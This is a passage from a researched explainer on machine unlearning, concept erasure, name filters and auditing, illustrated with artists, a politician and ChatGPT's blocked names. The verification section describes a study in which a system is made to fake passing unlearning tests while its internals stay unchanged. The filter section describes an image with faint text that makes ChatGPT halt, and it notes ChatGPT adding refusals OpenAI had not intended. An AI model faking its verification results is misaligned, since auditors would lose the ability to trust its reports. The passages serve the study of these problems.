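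| Method | Style still appears | Nearby words still drawn | Celebrity still appears | Nearby words still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64% | 70% | 63% | 48% |
| *Unified Concept Editing* | 36% | 70% | 0% | 37% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 41% | 68% | 2% | 43% |
| MACE | 20% | 47% | 0% | 24% |
| ESD | 10% | 38% | 9% | 20% |
| Receler | 4% | 34% | 1% | 23% |

When erasing styles, the two gentlest methods did almost no damage, but they left the style in more than half of the pictures that would have had it. When erasing celebrities, the same two methods removed the face almost completely and kept most of the nearby words, which fits the finding that a face depends on fewer layers. Moon and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure.

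Erasing a target can also damage a model's ability to draw things that do not resemble it but often appear in the same pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that many models that had unlearned Van Gogh could no longer draw stars properly. Models that had unlearned the tench, a fish, had trouble drawing fresh water, and models that had unlearned nudity sometimes failed to draw people at all.

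To measure this, they asked each model for pictures of stars and used CLIP to classify each one as "stars" or one of 80 everyday objects. CLIP classified 89% of the original model's pictures as stars. After Van Gogh was erased, that fell to 84% with *Unified Concept Editing*, 77% with ESD and only 5% with MACE. The scores agreed closely with human judgments across targets and methods, with a correlation of 0.905. MACE's result is surprising because the scores for other artists had barely changed in its developers' own tests, so testing other artists evidently isn't enough. These figures cover only stars, though, and cypresses or sunflowers may have fared differently.

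### Varying entanglement in the model

These experiments are consistent with the idea that entanglement causes the damage but don't prove it, because they compare different targets and methods in much the same model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

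Researchers trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The subject to forget was biology, about 3.7% of the text. They reserved a small group of weights in each layer for biology. During special training, biology articles could change only those weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with those weights switched off. This pushes the model to store biology apart from everything else. One model never had this training, one had it throughout, and the other four had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps.

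Three measures of the models' hidden states confirmed that biology became more separate as the share of special training grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent trains in reverse on biology, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently, and trains normally on other text.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on other text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their old values.
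- Representation misdirection disrupts the hidden states for biology, as described in the previous section.

The researchers stopped each run soon after the model became worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles. Past that point, a higher loss on biology reflects damage to the model rather than more forgetting.

The models were compared at the point where unlearning had raised their loss on biology by 0.4. With either weighted gradient ascent or representation misdirection, the damage to other subjects was about four times lower in the most disentangled models than in the ordinary one. Representation misdirection did very little damage to begin with, though, so its improvement is small in absolute terms. With weight divergence regularization, the damage was only 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped.

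Unlearning damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, more than knowledge of other subjects. The unlearning methods did nothing to protect these subjects. Disentangling reduced this damage about fourfold with weighted gradient ascent and slightly with weight divergence regularization, but made no clear difference with representation misdirection.

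Wybitul and colleagues caution that the special training may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that shared structure causes some of the damage.

It's harder to see how a company could use it for our painter. The company would have to set aside weights before training for her and for everyone else who might ask to be erased. It would also need labels that identify her material. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on neighboring subjects contained biology that nobody had labeled, and her students' pictures would pose the same problem. She is also a far smaller subject than biology, and a model might not learn much about her in a few weights of her own.

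### Protecting the neighbors

The obvious precaution when erasing someone from an existing model is to train it to preserve what it knows about a list of neighbors. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tried this with real people in Llama 3 8B. The researchers protected 20 neighbors during training and tested the model on 20 others. Methods based on gradient ascent and NPO still damaged what the model knew about the unprotected neighbors. A method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" about the targets, while preserving its other answers, did better.

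Lists have the same weakness in image generators. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called SalUn to erase Van Gogh's style while retraining the model on 20 kinds of object, including sandwiches and butterflies. The retraining didn't repair the damage to two other art styles, or to ordinary pictures of motorcycles and kitchens. They show this with example pictures, so the extent of the damage is unclear. But it fits the finding that damage from erasing a style spreads almost evenly, which means a short list of similar painters would miss most of it.

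*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* finds the neighbors automatically by searching a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, for those closest in meaning to the target. The method discards abstract terms and those with few page views, then ranks the rest by visual similarity. The edit weakens the target's directions in the cross-attention layers and restores part of what those directions share with the neighbors. Later steps find any regions of the picture that still respond to the target and blank them out internally.

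The researchers' method worked well for dogs and flowers. After they erased ten dog breeds at once, a classifier still recognized the erased breeds in 27% of pictures and the other breeds in 92%. *Unified Concept Editing* erased the ten breeds more completely, reducing recognition to 4%, but recognition of the other breeds fell to 10%. The researchers' method has an advantage partly because it activates an edit only when the prompt seems to mention its target, so prompts for other breeds usually run on an unedited model.

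The search for neighbors would work less well for artists. Filtering by page views removes the obscure painters who may be most at risk, and filtering out abstract terms might remove the names of movements. The researchers left artists out of their study of the method's separate stages because, they said, style lacks "neighbor-structured semantics".

Another way to limit damage is to choose carefully what the model draws instead of the target. Bui and colleagues compared seven kinds of replacement. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the target, while an unrelated subject was about as harmful as an empty prompt. A closely related subject worked best, such as a Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer. Their method searches for a replacement that differs from the target but that the edit would otherwise disturb. When they used it to erase five of ten objects at a time,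 a classifier's top five guesses included the correct object in 95.6% of pictures of the other five, compared with 97.6% before the edit and 56.1% with ESD.

The artist closest in style to our painter, however, may be one of her students. A user who typed her name would then get pictures in the student's style, which resembles hers. The company would have kept much of what she wanted removed and attached her name to someone else's style.

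Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to remove only what the target does not share. Their method builds on an earlier one that works on the values in cross-attention. The earlier method takes a value v and subtracts whatever part of it points in the target's direction, t. Upman and colleagues use a different direction, d:

d = Σ⁻¹ t

v_new = v − (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) d

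Here ⟨d, v⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Σ measures how strongly a small set of neighbors is present in each direction, plus a constant that controls the balance between erasing and preserving. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of t that the neighbors share. (The full formula also has a switch that reduces the edit for words unlike the target.)

In an invented example with two numbers, the first stands for loose brushwork, which a whole movement shares, and the second for something only our painter does. Σ is 10 for the first and 1 for the second, so if t is (4, 3), d is (0.4, 3).

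| | Before | After subtracting along t | After subtracting along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our painter | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (3.5, −0.5) |
| Another member of the movement | (5, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) | (4.9, −0.7) |

The earlier method removes the painter from the model completely, but it also badly damages what the model learned about her colleague. The new method hardly affects what it learned about him, but leaves most of the painter's brushwork in place.

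In the experiments, the new method erased Van Gogh slightly more strongly than the earlier one, as measured by CLIP. It changed pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio less, and those in Andy Warhol's style slightly more. When Upman and colleagues erased the cartoon characters Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, the new method damaged other subjects less than the earlier one did, but left more of Mickey.

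Kim and colleagues protect things that appear alongside the target. They collect words that match pictures of the target, drop those too close to it or unrelated to it, and train the model to keep the rest. After they erased Van Gogh this way, a classifier no longer found his style in images made from ordinary prompts, and the score for stars stayed about the same as in the original model, at 90%. General image quality was somewhat worse.

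### Sparing the movement or erasing it

The more the company protects the painter's neighbors in her movement, the more of her it may leave in the model. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the protected list one by one, the cats gradually came back. They show this in pictures and give no counts. The invented example above suggests that this happens because what the neighbors share with the target is also part of the target.

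In the ratings of McKernan and four other targets, real works by similar artists scored almost as high as Stable Diffusion's imitations. So a model that had learned nothing from our painter but could imitate a close colleague perfectly might produce pictures about as close to hers as the imitations she complained about.

If an artist mainly objects to people typing her name, erasing her but sparing her movement may still give her what she wants, because a stranger who knows only her name would have to find out which colleague to ask for. It won't satisfy her if she objects to the model being able to paint like her at all.

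If the company erases the movement, people who made no request also lose something, though how much is debatable. Some of her colleagues might be delighted if a model could no longer imitate them. Others may want people to be able to find and study their style, and users have a reasonable interest in styles whose creators died long ago. The loss to colleagues is clearer in the politician's case. If erasing her makes a model less accurate about her colleagues, it may start producing false claims about them, which none of them would welcome.

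Erasing the movement might not even work. Saha and colleagues erased broad categories such as "vehicle" and found that the models still drew particular members, such as cars. In six categories, this happened in more than 80% of cases. Erasing the members one after another was more effective. If the same is true of art movements, a model that has lost "Impressionism" may still paint a Monet when a user asks for one, and the company would have to erase each Impressionist by name.

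A clean separation would require the model to hold something that belongs to the painter alone, like the second number in the invented example. If her manner is only an unusual combination of things that other painters also do, an edit has to leave part of her manner behind or remove part of theirs. To test for a clean separation, researchers could show viewers images from the edited model. The viewers would have to no longer recognize her manner, whether the prompt gives her name, describes her work or names a colleague. They would also have to recognize her colleagues' manners, including those of obscure painters on no protected list, as well as they would in images from a model retrained without her works.

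No result for an artist meets that standard. The closest results are for faces. With the neighbor-aware method, a classifier recognized Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton in at most 1.3% of pictures after erasure, and the other celebrity in the same picture in 93% to 97%. Those are only three targets, and a celebrity who shares the picture is easier to preserve than a lookalike. Upman and colleagues report the most promising figures for painters, but they measured how much the pictures had changed and didn't ask viewers whose style they saw. They also tested painters as famous as Picasso and Monet, whose styles a model has probably learned well enough to survive an edit that would wipe out the style of a minor member of the same movement.

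## Blocking a name while the model stays the same

Editing a model to forget one person usually damages the information it stores about others. A company can avoid that damage by leaving the weights alone and adding filters that catch the person's name, or facts about them, in the model's inputs or outputs. This costs far less than retraining, and if the company blocks the wrong person, it can take the name off its list.

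### Where a system can intercept a name

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, other programs handle it before and after the language model does. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes the product as a stack of AI models and content filters.

A prompt check examines the request before the model receives it. The simplest kind looks for names on a list. A misspelling or a description such as "the Polish painter of dragons" gets past it, so companies also use language models to judge what a user is asking for. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request for a picture against the company's policies and refuses any that break them. Another model then checks the text again, along with any pictures the user uploaded.

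An output filter checks what the model has produced, so it can catch a name that the user never typed. OpenAI's image generator also has an output filter, which checks each picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for how the two kinds of check work together. The company used prompts designed to produce pictures that violate its policies, and the model produced 685 of them. These are the numbers that each check would have caught:

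| Caught by | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 |
| The image check only | 129 |
| The prompt check only | 60 |
| Neither | 27 |

The prompt check alone would have missed 23% of the prohibited pictures and the image check alone 13%, but together they missed 4%. When the model reasoned before drawing, the two checks together missed 12.5%, although the model produced prohibited pictures much less often. OpenAI gives no figures for artists' styles, which are probably harder to catch than nudity or gore, since even a network trained to compare styles couldn't reliably separate two Japanese print artists.

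In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which the right response is to decline. OpenAI says it trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information. This changes the weights, but it mainly teaches the model when to withhold information. One advantage for the politician is that a model that has learned not to give out home addresses may withhold hers even if she has never asked.

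The company also has to control web search, because ChatGPT can look a person up while it answers. Even a model retrained without any documents about the politician could find her address on a web page. To prevent that, the company has to exclude the page or filter the answer.

None of these checks protects a person when someone uses the model without going through them. Developers can reach OpenAI's models through a separate programming interface, the API, which may have different filters. If a company has published a model's weights, users can run it with no filters, and other companies may have built new models from it. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because the person whose data they contain often has no way of knowing they exist.

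### How to ask OpenAI for removal

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how a person can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. Anyone can apply, with or without an account, on the grounds that the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The applicant has to supply:

- the personal details that appear, such as a name, email address or phone number
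- links to specific chats in which they appear
- detailed reasons for removing them
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID
- a contact email address.

The request for links means the politician has to find the problem herself. She can't ask OpenAI to search the model for rumors about her. And since ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, a link shows only one possible answer.

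OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers how accurate, old and sensitive the information is, what harm it does, whether it comes from an official source, whether it concerns a crime and whether she was a child at the time. No single factor is decisive, though an important one can outweigh several others.

A public role counts against removal, but only for information connected with that role. The politician's voting record would almost certainly stay. Her health information and address are much more likely to be removed, because OpenAI gives extra weight to sensitive information and considers effects on a person's safety. A diagnosis that affected her ability to do her job would be a harder case. The rule also covers professional roles, so OpenAI might refuse a surgeon's or lawyer's request to remove information that helps people judge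 their services.

When an applicant reports false information about herself, OpenAI assesses its accuracy from what she sends and says it can't independently investigate disputed facts. A court decision would help her a lot, but if a chatbot has invented an affair, she may have no document that proves it never happened.

The procedure fits the painter and the novelist poorly. The examples are all of personal information, and OpenAI doesn't mention paintings, books or styles.

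OpenAI also doesn't mention the weights. It promises to prevent information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but doesn't say that it will delete anything from its training data, edit the model or leave the person out of the next one. It doesn't explain how it will recognize the information when a user asks for it in different words. The form's title, "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses", accurately describes suppression. However, the help page uses "erasure" and "right to be forgotten" as names for the same kind of request, so an applicant could easily believe she was getting more than suppression.

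An earlier dispute suggests that OpenAI had little else to offer. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It responded "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Ars Technica added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list. The names caused no trouble in the API, so the block was in a filter around the model, and the model itself could evidently still produce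 them.

OpenAI never explained why it blocked most of the names, but false statements by ChatGPT may explain some of them. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. The dispute ended when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Turley had not sued, and said OpenAI had never contacted him.

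Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI answered his deletion request by blocking his name. If so, OpenAI filtered his name instead of erasing his data. But Techdirt warns that all these explanations are partly speculation, and Mark Walters's case doesn't fit the pattern. He actually sued OpenAI for defamation, and his name worked normally.

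OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted the block within days. Until then, the filter affected everyone called David Mayer, probably hundreds or thousands of people, because it matched only the letters of the name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list.

Such a filter also lets strangers interfere. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture of an equation with "David Mayer" in faint lettering would make ChatGPT stop for no obvious reason. A website owner could add a blocked name to the site's pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them.

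Blocking can hurt the person it is supposed to protect. The political cartoonist Ted Rall wrote in The Wall Street Journal about false claims ChatGPT had made about him, including that he took a reporting trip to Uganda, a country he has never visited. The headline asked whether he should sue. In *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, Rall reports that the chatbot then stopped answering questions about him. He guesses that the headline made somebody at OpenAI nervous, but the company never replied to him.

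When Rall asked whether there were any left-wing cartoonists named Ted, ChatGPT began to answer and then broke off with the error message, as one would expect from an output filter. Rall had won a journalism award for cartoons in 1995, but when he asked who won it that year, ChatGPT named Jeff MacNelly, who according to Rall never won it. It also credited Rall's best-known book to a children's author.

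These may have been ordinary mistakes, but a filter could also produce this pattern without changing what the model knows. Suppose that in 100 attempts the model names Rall as the winner 70 times and MacNelly 30 times. The filter blocks the 70 correct answers and lets the 30 wrong ones through. Users then see only wrong answers, even though the model is right most of the time.

### Living artists and studio styles

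OpenAI has a general rule for pictures that doesn't depend on requests from individual artists. It released a new image generator in March 2025, along with its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, the company had added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist, a policy its documentation for the earlier generator DALL-E 3 had described in 2023.

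Within days, people were using the new generator to turn family photographs and famous images into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI largely encouraged this, according to Fortune (2025), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait as his profile picture. The company then clarified that it would still refuse to imitate "individual living artists" but would allow "broader studio styles". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, ChatGPT applied this rule inconsistently. It made some Ghibli-style pictures and refused others on copyright grounds, possibly because the language model was adding a restriction that OpenAI hadn't intended.

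The distinction is hard to defend as a way to protect style. Hayao Miyazaki, a founder of Studio Ghibli and an open critic of AI, is a living artist whose style largely defines the studio's. A user who isn't allowed to ask for Miyazaki's style can ask for Ghibli's and get much the same picture. Our painter works alone, so this rule protects her more than it protects him, at least if the system recognizes her name as a living artist's, which an obscure painter can't count on.

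OpenAI's system cards for its two 2026 image generators neither repeat the rule nor withdraw it. They report tests for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, but not how often the generators refuse to imitate an artist. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reports that since the 2025 change, public figures have had to opt out if they don't want the model to depict them.

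A more recent case exposes a gap in the rule. In the autumn of 2026, Andrew Deck reported for Nieman Lab that ChatGPT was adding real cartoonists' signatures to fake New Yorker cartoons, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) and Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (2026). The New Yorker is a magazine, so a request for one of its cartoons looks more like a request for a studio's style than for an artist's. A check for artists' names in the prompt finds none, but a cartoonist's name still appears in the picture. An output filter that read the lettering could block the signature, but it wouldn't change the drawing.

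### How Greg Rutkowski's style disappeared and came back

Rutkowski's name quickly became popular in prompts. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. By mid-September, his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that had collected more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). That is nearly 1% of the collection. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

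His work was unusually easy to learn from. He was prolific, and many of his pictures were online in good quality on ArtStation, a site for artists' portfolios. He had added descriptions in English, which help people with visual impairments and also label the pictures for a training program. An earlier image generator, Disco Diffusion, had also offered his name as an example prompt. "Unfortunately I became like a meme," he told Creative Bloq. Many of the people who typed his name may never have seen his paintings, since it had become shorthand for a high-quality image.

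Rutkowski thought at first that this might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his own name to check whether a client had published one of his pieces, and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. Stability AI's chief technology officer told artists who wanted their work taken out to contact LAION, the German nonprofit that had compiled the training data. The wife and manager of another painter, Steve Henderson, had written to Stability AI asking it to remove his work, and said she got no answer.

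His name stopped working in version 2.0 that November, and one user wrote, "What did you do to greg". Stability AI's founder, Mostaque, told The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists" (*Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder*, 2022). He didn't answer when the reporter asked whether the changes were meant to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

He blamed the change of text encoder, which could stop Rutkowski's name from working even if his pictures stayed in the training data. An encoder trained on many captioned Rutkowski paintings turns his name into numbers that already resemble those for "dramatic fantasy painting", so the image network has strong clues to his style before it learns anything about him itself. An encoder trained on few of them provides much less information. The image network may still have learned from all his pictures, but his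 name no longer clearly identifies what it learned.

The new encoder worked much like a name block. Users could easily get around it, because version 2.0 didn't change the copies of earlier versions they had already downloaded. According to The Decoder, Mostaque also told users that removing content from a trained model is difficult and adding it is much easier.

The Rutkowski generator that Harrison Dupré reported on in 2023 was a small add-on to Stable Diffusion. Developers usually make these with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each grid of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin grids:

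W_new = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The user trains only those numbers, on a small set of the artist's pictures. The resulting file is small enough to share easily. Anyone with the base model can add the file, and the company that made the base model can't withdraw the file.

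Writers face the same problem. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well AI systems and graduates of creative writing programs could imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the systems had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an individual author's complete works, the experts preferred its imitations, clearly for closeness to the author's style and by a smaller margin for quality. The median cost of training the model and generating the text was $81 per author.

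Short passages are much easier to write than a novel, and the $81 doesn't include the work of turning them into a book. Still, blocking the novelist's name in a chatbot prevents only the weaker kind of imitation, while anyone with his books and $81 can produce the stronger kind. OpenAI could check what customers upload for fine-tuning and refuse recognizable novels that are still in copyright, but nobody can do that for models people run on their own computers.

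### Whether blocking is only cosmetic

I think critics and defenders of name filters are right about different harms. Critics can object that a filter only hides what the model has learned, that it doesn't meet technical definitions of unlearning, and that the French privacy regulator accepts filters only when better measures would be disproportionate. Defenders can reply that many people complained about something that happened to them, not about the model's weights, and that a filter is a real remedy if it stops that from happening.

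Rutkowski complained that searches for his name would return pictures he hadn't made. "The results will be associated with my name, but it won't be my image," he said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, and he worried that this would confuse people who were just discovering his work. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* also describes falsely credited pictures making his own hard to find. These pictures carry his name largely because users typed it and then posted the prompt with the image. If the generator refuses the name, users have much less reason to attach it to the result. Blocking the name therefore addresses the cause of this harm, even if the model can still paint exactly like him. It does nothing about the pictures already online, and it helps only if the popular generators all adopt it. Nobody seems to have checked whether searches for his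 name improved after version 2.0.

However, the block has to be narrow. Refusing prompts that ask for work "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" protects his name, but refusing every mention of him would make him harder to find. Rall was trying to sell cartoons and books when a service with 200 million weekly users stopped acknowledging that he existed, which he called "not good for business".

The case for blocking is even stronger for false statements. ChatGPT falsely told a user that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. It mixed this with his real hometown and the correct number, ages and sexes of his children. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody could read it and believe it. An output that nobody sees can't do that harm. Looking for a false record to delete may not help, because the model can make up a crime that no document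 in its training data mentions.

Blocking a name is still worse than giving correct information. Blocking Hood's name hid the claim that he was a criminal, but it also hid the fact that he had exposed one of the scandals he was supposed to have taken part in. Web search can work better. According to heise online, ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT looking him up online. Noyb suspects that the data behind the error is still in the models. If so, the story could return whenever somebody uses the model without search, and Holmen would have no warning.

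Private facts are more dangerous to leave in the weights. Most people curious about the politician's address will give up when a chatbot refuses, but the person she has most reason to fear may keep trying. He can rephrase the question, ask in another language or switch to a model without the filter, and he needs only one correct answer. A filter that works 99% of the time might therefore be inadequate for her, though it would be very good for Rutkowski's search results.

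When people sell or circulate work under an artist's name, it is often more useful to act outside the model. PC Gamer reported that some people made pictures in Rutkowski's style and signed them as him. Blocking his name may discourage this, but it won't stop a determined forger, who can add the signature in an ordinary image editor. A marketplace can refuse to list the work. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars contributors of AI-generated work from using artists' names in titles, keywords or prompts, including in phrases like "in the style of". The fake New Yorker cartoons are different. OpenAI could prevent that harm with a filter, because the generator itself adds the signature, and the user may not have asked for one.

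Artists mention lost work more than any other harm, and blocking a name barely affects it. Rutkowski didn't blame the people who typed his name, but he told MIT Technology Review that the practice was "starting to look like a threat to our careers". A writer at New York Cartoons describes commissions that once paid the rent disappearing as soon as a client decides that "close enough" will do, and such a client doesn't need anyone's name. In September 2026, Popverse's *The Baltimore Sun's AI cartoons have drawn a blistering response* reported that the newspaper's staff had begun making editorial cartoons with AI, 13 months after it fired its cartoonist. The main association of American editorial cartoonists objected in an open letter.

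Neither a name filter nor removing the fired cartoonist's drawings from the weights would have saved that job, because a model trained on other artists' drawings could still produce a usable editorial cartoon. Completely removing any one artist would therefore do no more to protect jobs than blocking a name. A measure that applies to many artists at once might help, such as a license fee or a newspaper's decision to keep paying people.

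The charge is most clearly right about consent. Some artists object that a company used their work without asking, whatever the model does with it afterwards. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told MIT Technology Review that this is personal as well as financial, because art is so closely tied to its maker. No change to the outputs resolves that complaint. Blocking an artist's name can even make her position worse, because typing it into the generator was the easiest way for her to find out that the model had learned from her work.

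## Checking whether the person is gone

When a company tells the painter it has removed her from its image generator, it might mean that her works are no longer in its training data, that the model's weights are what they would have been without her works, or only that the model no longer produces pictures like hers. Each claim needs different evidence. A current list of training files can support the claim about data, but it isn't evidence about a model trained on an older list. Comparing the model with one retrained without her works can provide evidence about the weights. The claim about outputs has to be tested separately because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, even correct retraining guarantees nothing about what a model will produce.

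There is no agreed standard for judging a model's outputs. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch's style, and whether erasing Munch should leave Van Gogh's intact. Until someone decides, a tester who still finds Munch's style after Van Gogh has been erased can't call the result a success or a failure.

### A definition of approximate unlearning

The claim about weights does have a precise standard, which Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, set out. Let F be the works to forget. Let U be the model that results from training on everything and then unlearning F, and let R be a model trained without F. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. A method achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every choice of F and every set S of possible models,

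P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(R ∈ S) + δ

P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(U ∈ S) + δ

The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ in proportion, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, unlearning gives exactly the same distribution of models as retraining. (Strictly, R can come from any suitable training procedure that never uses F.)

This resembles differential privacy but suits the painter much better. Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so an ε of 0.1 grew to 40 for her 400 pictures. Here F can be all 400 pictures, and ε is still 0.1.

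The definition limits what any membership test can achieve. Such a test takes a model and tries to determine whether certain data was ever in its training set. Let S be the set of models for which the tester answers yes. Then P(R ∈ S) is the rate of false alarms and P(U ∈ S) is the rate of correct detections, so

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε at 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a tester who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can detect at most about 1.1% of unlearned models, plus δ. If δ is negligible, the tester would wrongly flag 10 out of 1,000 models that were never trained on the painter's work and correctly flag at most about 11 out of 1,000 that had unlearned it, regardless of computing power.

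Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much either. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives a limit that holds at every false-alarm rate. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most

1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

which is about five percentage points when ε is 0.1 and δ is zero.

Few methods come with such a guarantee. Most of the proofs assume that the error curve has a single simple valley, which is not true of deep networks, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods that don't need this assumption. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all the methods with proofs are for classifiers and similar models and do not carry over directly to generative AI. The guarantee also wouldn't cover style, since even a retrained model can learn the painter's style from her students' work.

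### Auditing a method

An auditor can use the same inequality to refute a company's claim. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a research competition, estimates ε from a test's error rates. If, hypothetically, a test catches half of the unlearned models with a 1% false alarm rate, and δ is zero, then e^ε must be at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9. A company that promised an ε of 0.1 would have broken its promise.

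Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit on this principle:

1. They divide part of the training data into batches and choose half of the batches at random.
2. They train a model on the chosen batches and the rest of the data, then apply the unlearning method to the chosen batches.
3. Using only the resulting model, they guess which batches it had trained on. They can skip batches they are unsure about.
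4. They repeat this with new random choices and count the correct guesses.

If the method works, every run should produce nearly the same kind of model no matter which batches went in, so about half the guesses should be right. A formula converts any surplus of correct guesses into a minimum value for ε.

The experiments used small photographs and Shakespeare's text. Two methods with proofs had very small minimum values of ε, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and further training on the material to keep, often had minimum values above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of more than a thousand billion billion, which amounts to no guarantee.

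A small minimum value doesn't prove that a method works, since a more skilled tester might find a larger one. The auditor also has to train many models, run the unlearning method on them, and know their starting weights and the order of the data. A company could do this with a small model, but an outsider couldn't do it with a commercial image generator.

### Questions, classifiers and human judges

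Most published tests of forgetting measure only a model's outputs. Testers ask a language model a set of questions, or have a classifier or human judges look for the painter's style in generated pictures. The earlier sections described several ways these tests go wrong. For example, one style classifier would have given near-perfect forgetting scores to unedited image generators.

A clean result also doesn't prove that the information is gone. If a chatbot doesn't give the politician's address in 300 attempts, it could still give it up to about 1% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to questions like the ones the testers asked.

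A dishonest company can also prepare for the test, since it controls what its system returns. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made a system give the responses needed to pass output tests while leaving its internal representations unchanged. On average, it wrongly passed the tests in 97.0% of cases in one group of experiments and 97.7% in the other.

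They propose checking the model's internal activity instead. Their verifier runs data through the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, then compares the intermediate calculations. For instance, it checks whether the forgotten examples have moved away from their old positions and neighbors. It was correct in 98.9% and 94.9% of cases and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive responses.

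This requires the company to give the verifier access to both models' internals. A change in internal activity also doesn't show that the edited model matches a retrained one. An edit could scramble how the model represents the painter's pictures and still leave it able to paint like her in some other way.

### Membership tests

Membership tests rely on the fact that a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. But some pictures are easy for any model, so a good tester trains one group of models to learn and then unlearn a picture, trains another group that never sees it, and compares the two groups' errors on it.

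In an invented example, the errors average 1.6 in models that unlearned the picture and 2.0 in models that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the errors follow bell curves and the company's model has an error of 1.7, that error is about 2.7 times as likely for a model that unlearned the picture as for one that never saw it. One picture gives only weak evidence, but a tester could combine the results for many.

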